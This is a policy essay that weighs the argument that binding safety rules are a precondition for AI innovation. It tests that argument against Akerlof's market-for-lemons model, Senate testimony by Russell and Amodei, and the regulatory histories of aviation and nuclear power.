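# Regulation as a precondition for innovation: the aviation and nuclear analogy in AI policy

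## What is the argument, and who has made it?

In AI policy, some advocates of regulation argue that a hazardous technology needs clear, binding rules on how safe its products and operations must be before people will trust it, adopt it and pay for its further development. They are responding to a common objection from companies that the safety regulation of hazardous industries slows innovation.

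This claim, the precondition argument, relies on analogies with aviation and nuclear power. Its advocates say that passengers board planes they cannot inspect because a public authority has checked the design and licensed the pilot. They also say that the 1986 Chernobyl accident did the nuclear industry more damage than any regulator ever had. If they are right, a minister who cares only about growth has as much reason to want safety rules as one who worries about catastrophe.

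### The premises and the conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. People hold back from a hazardous technology when they cannot judge its safety for themselves.
2. Clear safety rules supply the missing trust.
3. A major accident costs an industry more than rules do. This is the accident claim.
4. AI resembles aviation and nuclear power in these respects.

Trust and accidents are separate reasons to regulate. A lack of public trust would justify rules even if no serious accident ever happened, and the argument about accidents would justify them even if the public already used the technology without worry. An opponent therefore has to rebut both arguments or deny that AI is like aviation and nuclear power.

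Advocates also draw conclusions of different strengths, sometimes within a single text. The weakest is that safety rules are compatible with innovation, which one flourishing regulated industry is enough to show. A stronger conclusion is that rules help innovation. Showing this requires comparing the industry with what it would have been under looser rules, which nobody can observe directly. The strongest is that innovation requires safety rules, and a single hazardous technology that people adopted on a large scale without them would refute it. Strictly, "precondition" fits only this last conclusion, and most of the evidence offered supports something weaker.

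### How a rule could create trust

The economics behind the trust premise comes from George Akerlof, who in 1970 described the used-car trade as a "market for lemons", where a lemon is a bad car that looks like a good one. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so the price falls again. Trade can stop even though many buyers would pay a fair price for a good car.

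Some invented numbers illustrate the role a regulator might play. Suppose half of all products of some kind are safe and worth 100 to a buyer, and the other half are unsafe and worth nothing. A safe one costs 70 to make. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 50, so makers of safe products leave the market. Now suppose a regulator introduces a test that every safe product passes.

| Test | Most a buyer will pay | Cost of a safe product, with test | Do safe makers sell? |
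|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 | No |
| Catches every unsafe product, costs 10 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Catches every unsafe product, costs 40 | 100 | 110 | No |
| Passes half the unsafe products, costs almost nothing | about 67 | about 70 | No |

Out of 100 products, the weak test passes 50 safe ones and 25 unsafe ones. Two in three approved products are therefore safe, so buyers will pay 67. If a test passes a share *q* of the unsafe products, buyers will pay 100/(1 + *q*). A test that costs 10 can therefore pass at most a quarter of the unsafe products before the market shuts again, which means that lax regulation can shut the market just as expensive regulation can.

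The result also depends on what share of products is safe to begin with. If 80 per cent were safe, buyers would pay 80 for an untested one, makers of safe products would stay, and the market would remain open without a compulsory test. But that assumes a bad product is merely worthless. If it injures its owner, and so is worth minus 100, the average value drops to 60 and the market closes again. The mechanism is strongest where failures are grave, even if they are rare. It also requires buyers to know roughly what the odds are. Buyers who wrongly believe that nearly everything is safe keep buying, so a test protects them without enlarging the market.

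None of this shows that the tester has to be a government. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and chain stores, as well as licensing, among the institutions that counteract the problem. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has done much to explain why the state might do something that a brand cannot. He studies approval regulation, in which the maker must show a regulator that a product is safe before anyone may sell or use it. His main case, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), is the US Food and Drug Administration.

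A patient who takes a drug and recovers often cannot tell whether the drug worked, so guarantees and repeat custom are weak signals of quality. An agency that can keep a drug off the market gives companies a reason to run trials they might otherwise skip, and gives doctors and patients a reason to believe the results. This works only while the agency has a reputation for rejecting bad drugs. The same veto can also delay or deter a good drug, as the test costing 40 does in the table.

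### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in November 2021, just after the government had published a National AI Strategy and promised a White Paper on regulation. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021) argued that regulation was the missing part of the government's plan to make Britain an "AI superpower". The report drew on the institute's own research and on two expert workshops in April and May 2021 with academics, AI researchers, civil servants, regulators and civil-society organisations. It does not list AI companies or their investors among the participants, which is a weakness in a document about what companies need.

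They argue that regulation serves innovation in three ways: it lets companies experiment without fear of legal, reputational or ethical exposure, gives the public the confidence to embrace AI, and preserves British firms' access to foreign markets.

Of these, only public confidence works through Akerlof's mechanism. Legal clarity would help even a firm whose customers already trusted it completely. Market access depends on what other governments do. The European Commission had proposed its own AI rules that April, and Farmer and Parker warn that British systems could be excluded if they don't match the standards of large trading blocs. That is a good reason for a British firm to meet European rules, but a weaker reason for a British law, because the firm can meet those rules without one.

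Farmer and Parker's best-known image compares regulation to brakes, on the reasoning that good brakes let a driver go fast. The comparison implies that rules help, but elsewhere they go further and call a regulatory framework "a necessary condition" for a world-leading AI sector. Their introduction cites Britain's life sciences and financial technology firms as precedents.

The workshop experts were more cautious about the biomedical precedent. They credited Britain's success there to demanding standards, interpreted pragmatically and enforced rigorously, but some doubted that the same approach would work for AI. Biomedicine has strict routes into practice, whereas a regulator can hardly keep track of who is building and deploying AI. Some also observed that a British approval would be worth less to an AI company than a European one because the British market is smaller. This is true of certificates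 in general, and it limits what any mid-sized country can gain from issuing them.

What Farmer and Parker recommend is fairly specific:

- a central body to develop statutory rules for AI that apply across all sectors, with codes of practice from each existing regulator;
- more money for regulators, formal arrangements for sharing staff and intelligence, and possibly new powers;
- stronger transparency standards, and legal protection for the journalists, researchers and whistleblowers who hold developers to account.

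They want rules that apply before harm occurs, because judges can develop the law only after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. Most of the workshop experts saw little benefit in a single new AI regulator writing and enforcing detailed rules.

The government's White Paper, published a year late in March 2023, named greater public trust as one of its aims. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply and created central functions to monitor and coordinate their work, but it did not put any of the principles into statute. Ministers thus agreed with the institute that trust matters, but not that it requires binding rules. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Parliament had not passed any by the start of December 2026.

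Farmer and Parker also warn that the phrase "building public trust", which they use themselves, puts the burden on the public to be more trusting and can overlook the root issue of whether AI systems deserve trust. They don't take the point further, but it also implies that rising adoption after a new law is poor evidence that the law made anything safer. A certificate that people believed for no good reason would increase sales just as much as an accurate one, at least until the failures came to light.

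### Russell and Amodei in the Senate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and author of a standard AI textbook, brought aviation and nuclear power into the argument. He testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, and made rather different points in his written and spoken statements.

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) responded to commentators who thought AI impossible to regulate. He wrote that governments had regulated other risky technologies "(reasonably) successfully", and named nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that far more rules apply to sandwiches than to AI. In each case, he wrote, the provider must show that the product meets specified safety criteria before selling or deploying it, and he said "so be it" of any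 provider that cannot.

This is approval regulation, which Russell presents as a question of who bears the burden of proof. He does not claim in his written testimony that the rules made these industries grow. His closest remark is that restaurants need roughly ten permits and compulsory training for every employee, yet about 50,000 new ones open in the United States each year. That is decent evidence that permits are compatible with a lively trade, but not that they cause restaurants to open.

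The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records Russell telling senators in his spoken testimony that "there is no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. This argument is incomplete. Removing dangerous products is no real loss, but a rule can also keep safe products off the market when proving their safety costs too much or takes too long.

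His better argument was that systems should be recalled if they break certain rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons, and kept off the market until the company can demonstrate that the fault will never recur. A recall could put a company out of business, so companies would have a strong incentive to understand how their systems work, or to redesign them until they did. By the figures Russell had seen, about $10 billion a month was flowing into start-ups pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people at every relevant task. No government research budget could match that, and he thought the threat of recall would turn some of the money towards safety.

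Such a rule can help at least one kind of innovation for reasons unrelated to public trust. It is an *ex post* remedy, whereas Russell's written principle is *ex ante*. He wanted both, having conceded in writing that nobody yet knew how to state a criterion that would rule out only the most dangerous systems.

Russell came closest to Akerlof when he discussed auditing. He told the subcommittee that equity markets would collapse if companies could make up their quarterly figures, and that societies have built up a regulated profession of auditors for that reason. He was talking about disinformation, but the example is a clearer case of the precondition argument than anything he said about aviation that day, because outsiders cannot check the product, an independent party checks it for them, and the market depends on the check.

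Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI to aircraft in more detail at the same hearing. He said that models of the near future would be like cars or aeroplanes, very useful machines that "can be lethal if designed incorrectly or misused", and that they should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. He later asked the senators to imagine themselves a few years after the invention of flight, looking at these big machines and wondering how to tell whether one would crash. He wanted a system of rules that would incorporate each new lesson about what makes planes safe more or less automatically.

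Amodei's version differs from Russell's in two ways. He did not deny that there is a trade-off, and spoke of a difficult balance between reducing AI's risks and getting the most from its benefits. He also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that without good measurement the whole apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". In the terms of the worked example, he feared a test that passes too many unsafe products. Such a test protects few people and stops reassuring buyers once they notice how weak it is.

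Russell has since continued to argue that developers should bear the burden of proof. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, Russell (2023) asked that developers "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems are safe before release, and added that nuclear power, aviation and medicines already work this way. Fortune (2023) reported that he had asked the audience at a London festival that September whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested. He also complained there that governments had spent decades hearing that regulation stifles innovation. He repeated the demand for proof in a January 2026 interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), but granted that "safe" is much easier to define for an aeroplane than for AI.

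### The accident claim

In an interview for Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that an accident would do an industry more harm than rules would. He did not make this claim in either of his Senate statements or in his spoken evidence. The interview took place some weeks after the March 2023 open letter, signed by Russell, that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. The podcast came out in August.

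He said the way to destroy an industry is to "let it continue unregulated until it has a massive disaster". He argued that Chernobyl had "decimated the entire global nuclear industry" and that the number of new plants commissioned each year had fallen by a factor of about ten, though he gave no source for the figure. He had a graver worry about AI, which was that people who lose control of systems more powerful than themselves do not regain it, and that the fate of the industry would then be the least of their concerns.

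Russell made the boldest version of the argument in the same interview. He said people board aeroplanes because they trust them, and they trust them because aircraft design and pilot training are heavily regulated. He also said that regulated technologies in general "wouldn't exist" without the rules.

Yet his nuclear example fits the claim badly. Later in the conversation he remarked that nuclear power had had "regulation from the beginning", and that almost all the industry's effort went into safety. He also said that corners were cut in the Chernobyl design. So by his own account, the industry that suffered was regulated. The example illustrates contagion, in which a failure at one badly designed plant ruins the prospects of careful operators in other countries. This supports rules that bind everybody. It also means that a country which regulates well on its own gets less protection than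 the accident claim suggests, because its industry's prospects still depend on the worst operator abroad.

Russell also complained to the World Economic Forum that companies were releasing AI systems onto "hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people". Those people tried the systems without waiting for safety rules, so for AI his case has to rest more on the danger of an accident than on any current shortage of users.

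More recently, Russell has used Chernobyl to make a different point. At a summit in New Delhi, he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on that scale could jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he attributes a similar view to the unnamed head of a leading AI company. This executive expects governments to intervene only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and considers that the best case because the alternative is that they never intervene. Russell interprets such remarks as signs that company heads want governments to broker an agreement among them or impose control. The executive's remark is weak evidence of what the industry believes, because it is second-hand and its source is anonymous.

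The phrase then appeared in the title of Russell's Guardian column of 17 June 2026, "Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?" According to a summary on the news site AInauten, he called for licensing and minimum safety standards, like those for nuclear power, aircraft or buildings, before companies build and release frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

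The executive's forecast is hard to reconcile with the accident claim. If a disaster leads to rules, and rules lead to trust, an industry could come out of a disaster stronger, and its leaders would have less commercial reason to press for rules beforehand. Russell's use of Chernobyl requires that the public turn away from an industry after a disaster and stay away whatever rules follow. Aviation and nuclear power have both had disasters, but they fared very differently afterwards.

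## Did safety regulation make commercial aviation possible?

The strongest evidence for the precondition argument is that American aviation firms asked for safety rules when they had none. A small group of executives and enthusiasts began lobbying Congress in 1921, as van der Linden recounts in *Airlines and Air Mail* (2002). Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the government".

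Serious operators wanted regulation for commercial reasons. After the First World War anyone could buy a surplus military trainer and sell rides in it without a licence or an inspection. Airlines faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance, according to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, and investors kept away. Like the sellers of good used cars in Akerlof's market, serious operators stood to gain from an inspector who could tell them apart from the rest. Van der Linden stresses that they wanted operating rules to promote safety but not economic control of their business.

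President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It made the secretary of commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Detailed rules followed on 31 December. Aircraft in interstate commerce needed a licence, as did their pilots and mechanics, and anyone who failed to apply risked a $500 fine, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, a sketch of the first federal regulator. The first type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, went to a three-seat open biplane. These rules were short by later standards. Parks (2011), in *The first regulations*, puts the modern rulebook at more than 3,600 pages, so the industry's wish for regulation in 1926 is poor evidence that it needed rules that elaborate.

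Scheduled airlines carried fewer than 50,000 passengers in 1927, about 400,000 in 1930 and 3 million in 1940, according to the US Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003).

Safety improved less steadily. The newspaper article *World's Air Travel* gives League of Nations figures showing one passenger death for every 2.4 million passenger-miles in the United States over five years in the late 1920s. By 1933 there were 22 million passenger-miles per death, according to Time's *Science* column. That figure fell as low as 10 million in 1936 and did not pass its 1933 level until 1939, when it jumped to 82 million. Passenger numbers still doubled between 1933 and 1938.

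### Mail contracts and better aircraft

The new rules coincided with a large subsidy. In 1925 Congress had allowed the Post Office to pay private companies up to four-fifths of the postage to fly the mail. By the end of that year the Post Office had awarded nine contracts and companies had formed to bid for more, as the government review *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* records. One contractor, Western Air Express, began regular passenger flights from Los Angeles to Salt Lake City three days after Coolidge signed the Act, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). The first federal safety rules came seven months later.

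The airlines came before the regulator, but not before all safety requirements. Van der Linden notes that the Post Office made its contractors obtain certificates of airworthiness for both pilots and aircraft, because no civil regulation yet existed. The Post Office was a large enough customer to impose this crude form of approval by contract.

Besides regulating aviation, the government built lit airways and radio beacons under the Act, and pilots could not have kept a night schedule without them. Meanwhile, manufacturers were producing lighter engines and all-metal airframes, and Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in May 1927 made flying fashionable just as the government issued its first licences. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, was the first airliner that could make money from passengers alone.

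Van der Linden concludes that a trustworthy airline system could not have existed without government promotion of safety, and that the airlines could not have survived without government money. The second claim is easier to demonstrate, because well-run airlines without mail contracts had already failed, and mail revenue did not depend on public trust in the safety of flying. Safety rules probably mattered more once airlines depended on passenger revenue, but by then the aircraft were also faster and more comfortable. The history supports the claim that safety rules helped commercial aviation, but it can't show that they were indispensable, because every major aviation country introduced them early and most also subsidised their airlines.

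### How approval works now

A manufacturer that wants a type certificate first agrees with the regulator on which requirements apply to the design and how it will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then does the tests and calculations, and the regulator, or engineers acting for it, checks the results. The factory needs a separate production approval, and each aircraft it builds needs an airworthiness certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still order owners to inspect or modify aircraft already in service.

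The best-known requirement is that each catastrophic fault must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A fault is catastrophic if it is likely to destroy the aircraft or kill most people aboard. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how engineers work through every function of an aircraft and set each function's permitted failure probability according to how critical it is.

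Regulators derived the figure from the accident record. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and shared the allowance equally among them:

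10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Nobody can directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumption of independence, and the calculation omits any fault that nobody has classed as catastrophic.

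Accident investigators exist partly to find regulators' mistakes. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Commerce Department both regulated aviation and investigated accidents, so it could end up judging its own work. Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to make a rule. After a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing 92 people, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

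### The safety record, and how much of it is due to rules

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures risk by the number of passenger boardings per passenger death worldwide. The table combines his latest results, from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, with those in an earlier MIT News report.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
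| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Airline passengers' risk of death fell by a factor of 39 in about half a century. In 1929, according to figures in the newspaper article *Aeroplane Flying*, one in every 9,600 passengers on American scheduled airlines had been killed.

The year 2025 was worse than recent ones. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, up from seven accidents and 244 deaths in 2024. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June and the January collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths. With roughly five billion passengers that year, about one in 12.7 million died, which is close to Barnett's latest figure. The five-year average has improved over the past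 decade, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

Some advocates of AI regulation give rules most of the credit. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, link increasingly strict regulation to a more than thousandfold improvement in aviation safety since 1959. They compare safety before and after, but during that period jet engines also replaced piston engines, and airlines acquired weather radar and flight simulators. In Barnett's figures, the risk roughly halved every decade for forty years with no obvious break, which also suggests that no single reform explains the improvement.

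Woolard (2026), in the undergraduate history thesis *Divided by Design*, makes a better case for the regulators. She argues that technology improves safety across an industry only when everyone uses it correctly, and that competing airlines won't all do so voluntarily. The ground-proximity warning is a good example. Engineers invented it and some airlines had already fitted it, but the FAA required it in the rest of the fleet. American private flying, which has looser rules, also suggests that regulation helps. All 321 of the country's civil aviation deaths in 2024 occurred outside the scheduled airlines, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. But private pilots also have less training and simpler aircraft, so the rules explain only part of the difference.

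It seems reasonable to credit engineers with most of the safety improvements and regulation with spreading them faster and further than competition would have. Nobody has convincingly quantified either contribution. Even a good regulatory system misses hazards. After the Washington collision, investigators found that the FAA had not acted on records of more than 15,000 close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport in just over three years.

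### Safety rules stayed when control of fares ended

From 1938 the federal government also decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress began to dismantle this economic regulation in 1978 but left the safety rules in place. Aviation therefore flourished under both kinds of regulation for forty years, and the industry has since done well without the economic kind.

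Passenger numbers rose from 275 million in 1978 to 666 million in 2000, according to the Census Bureau, while the average fare per mile fell 38 per cent after inflation. Fatal accidents averaged 0.79 per million departures in the five years to 1978 and 0.28 in the five years to 2000. The record shows no sign of a general decline in safety, although critics had feared that airlines under price pressure would skimp on maintenance.

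Fares fell after deregulation in 1978, but they had been falling at much the same yearly rate since 1950, and traffic had grown fourteenfold by 1978, so the decline doesn't prove that economic regulation had crippled the industry. Better evidence comes from airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which were exempt from federal control of fares but not from federal safety rules. They often charged about half as much as the regulated airlines did on routes of similar length. Strict safety rules were evidently compatible with cheap flying, and it was the rules on fares and entry that kept prices up.

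Ten years after deregulation, Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, called for more investment in the FAA. Woolard treats this as a sign that the industry recognised the need for strong oversight. It may be, but Crandall was also willing to accept limits on competition, which a large established airline has its own reasons to favour.

### Two crashes and the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a good modern test of the accident claim because Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep regulatory requirements light, and the result was catastrophic.

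The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, and it played down MCAS to regulators and airlines. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

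The MAX had a valid type certificate. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, a long-standing practice that spares the agency from having to match the manufacturer's expertise. Boeing had not classed a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so the one-in-a-billion requirement never applied. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. The MAX fits that record only because the error was in the specification for MCAS, which the software followed.

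Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, with China acting two days before the United States, where it stayed grounded for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, and a year later it agreed to pay another $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A second sensor and some simulator training would have cost far less, so the accident claim holds for the company.

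Worldwide airline traffic grew by about 4 per cent in 2019, even though the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for most of the year. Growth was slower than in 2018, but passengers could fly on other aircraft, and airlines could order from Airbus. An advocate of regulation might reply that people kept flying because they trusted regulators to ground a dangerous aeroplane. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because traffic also grew fast in the 1930s, when flying was much more dangerous.

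*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, found a similar pattern in earlier crashes. It examined fatal accidents at American airlines between 1960 and 1985. On average, an airline's shareholders lost about 1 per cent of the value of their stock after an accident. Accidents had little effect on passenger demand before deregulation, and the evidence of an effect after deregulation was weak. These findings undermine the idea that one crash will stop people from flying, but they strengthen a different case for safety rules. If an airline loses few customers after a fatal crash, the market gives it too little reason to be careful.

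### The end of the passenger airship

Airships look like a better example of a disaster destroying an industry. The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. No airship carried paying passengers across an ocean again.

Aeroplanes were already replacing airships when the *Hindenburg* burned in May 1937. Pan American had begun carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in October 1936, and it opened an Atlantic service in 1939. The *Hindenburg* needed two or three days for a crossing that a flying boat could make in about one. The United States also refused to sell Germany helium, which doesn't burn, for the ship's successor, and then war broke out. The fire hastened an end that was probably coming anyway, because passengers with a faster alternative had little reason to wait for a safer airship.

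### Where rules held aviation back

The clearest case of a rule blocking a kind of flight is the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The FAA adopted it in 1973 to protect people on the ground from sonic booms, so it was a noise rule rather than a safety rule. It was also badly designed for innovation because it banned a speed instead of limiting noise. A manufacturer that found a way to fly fast quietly would still have had no American overland market.

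Supersonic airliners faced other obstacles besides the 1973 ban on supersonic flight. Congress had stopped funding an American one in 1971, and the Anglo-French Concorde burned so much fuel that it was expensive to fly on any route. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. On 6 June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to adopt a final noise standard by June 2027.

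Light aircraft are a more difficult case. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped building piston-engined aeroplanes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, some over decades-old aircraft. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over light aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. Output recovered to a few thousand a year but never came near its old peak, so liability can't have been the only cause of the decline. Recession, high interest rates and a huge stock of used aeroplanes had also hurt sales.

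Certification is a weak explanation for the sudden collapse, because the popular models already had their type certificates, but it better explains what happened afterwards. Getting a new design or even a new instrument approved was expensive, and makers had to recover the cost from very few sales, so many kept selling designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Builders of kit aircraft, which don't need a type certificate, fitted cheap electronic displays years before owners of certified aeroplanes could. The FAA began to relax the requirements for such equipment in 2016, and the following year it replaced many of its detailed design rules for light aircraft with broader performance standards. Kit aircraft have a worse accident record than factory-built ones, so the old system did provide some safety, but it also kept useful safety equipment out of thousands of cockpits.

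## Was nuclear power held back by accidents or by regulation?

American airlines were flying before Congress regulated them, but private nuclear power in the United States began with a law. A 1946 Act had given the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run power stations under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, while the government kept ownership of the fissionable material. One sponsor called nuclear power a "socialist island" in a capitalist economy, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

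A licence was not enough to get reactors built, because manufacturers said they would not go ahead while exposed to the uninsured cost of an accident. Insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per plant, and a 1957 government study put the worst case at $7 billion in property damage alone. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public indemnity and barred claims above the combined total. Victims of the worst case could therefore have recovered about 8 per cent of their losses.

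This is good evidence for a precondition in the strict sense, because companies said they would not build without the law. But the law they wanted protected them from liability, and its cap is a subsidy as well as a rule. The cap shifts the cost of a very large accident from the operator to the public, which weakens the operator's reason to prevent one. Safety licensing made that bargain easier to defend, though nobody knows whether the public would have accepted reactors without it. The commission also had to promote the industry it licensed, until Congress split it up and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975.

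### What the three accidents did

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse, and the reactor released radioactive material for about nine days. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three cores melted.

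Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had shut its last reactor by 1990. After Fukushima, Japan took its whole fleet offline and had restarted only 14 reactors by the end of 2024. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. It closed working plants because of an accident caused by a tsunami in Japan, so Russell is right, in his account of Chernobyl, that an accident in one country can set back nuclear power in others.

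The most ambitious estimate of Chernobyl's effect comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They compared the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries, allowing for fixed differences between countries. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on whether they also controlled for income or national trends. The fall was 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 democracies and at most 0.3 in the other 19 countries. Multiplying the lowest overall estimate by 34 countries and 38 years gives

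0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors,

compared with 441 in operation worldwide.

That is probably too many to blame on the accident. Chernobyl affected every country, so there is no control group, and the estimate includes anything else that slowed reactor building after 1986, such as that year's collapse in oil prices. It also counts reactors in operation, which lag orders by a decade or more. American utilities had almost stopped ordering by 1975, and most of their earlier orders that weren't cancelled were in service by the late 1980s, so the American count would have levelled off around then anyway. The same lag may explain why Three Mile Island seems to have had so little effect on construction, which Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) finds surprising.

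Makarin and colleagues are more persuasive on how an accident harms the industry. Fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40 per cent relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially when the vote was close. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions began making more anti-nuclear speeches in 1987. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies. An accident can therefore give an industry's competitors a political opportunity, and much of the harm then comes through regulation or delay.

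The damage can also reduce safety. Utilities kept old reactors running longer because they had fewer new ones, and older reactors have more incidents.

Public opinion recovers, but slowly. Gallup found 62 per cent of Americans in favour of nuclear energy in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. This counts against the claim that accidents turn people away for good, but a company can't easily wait 14 years for permission to build. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) consider sustained public confidence key to siting and building plants.

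### American orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

American reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so the accident can't have caused the collapse. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978. They had already cancelled dozens by the time of the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Demand for electricity had changed as well as safety regulation. It had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles demand every decade, and utilities ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 3 per cent, and many planned reactors no longer had prospective customers.

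Interest rates rose too, which hurt nuclear power especially because most of a plant's costs come before it sells any electricity. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion before interest and the owner spends the money evenly over the construction period. The table shows the total cost on completion, including interest.

| Time to build | At 5 per cent interest | At 12 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.11 billion | $1.27 billion |
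| 12 years | $1.33 billion | $2.01 billion |

Either delay or expensive borrowing alone leaves the bill at about $1.3 billion, but together they take it to $2 billion. Construction did slow down by about this much. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while the same types routinely needed 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

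Regulation caused some of that delay. Regulators issued new requirements throughout the 1970s and applied many of them to plants under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, accepts that the effect of these rules is hard to separate from the effects of bad management and design decisions, and that some of the rules had a justification. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around cables that controlled safety equipment. The fire showed that one small mistake could disable several safety systems at once.

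### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Critics of nuclear regulation particularly dislike the ALARA principle, which requires operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Operators must keep doses below a fixed limit and then reduce them further as far as is reasonable. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the principle rests on the linear no-threshold model. This model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose.

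The objection is that how much protection counts as reasonable may depend on what the industry can afford. If coal plants produce electricity for five cents a unit and a new reactor could produce it for four, a regulator can treat the spare cent as money available for more protection. The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that this prevents nuclear power from ever becoming much cheaper than its competitors. Under a fixed limit, a company that found a cheaper design could keep the savings.

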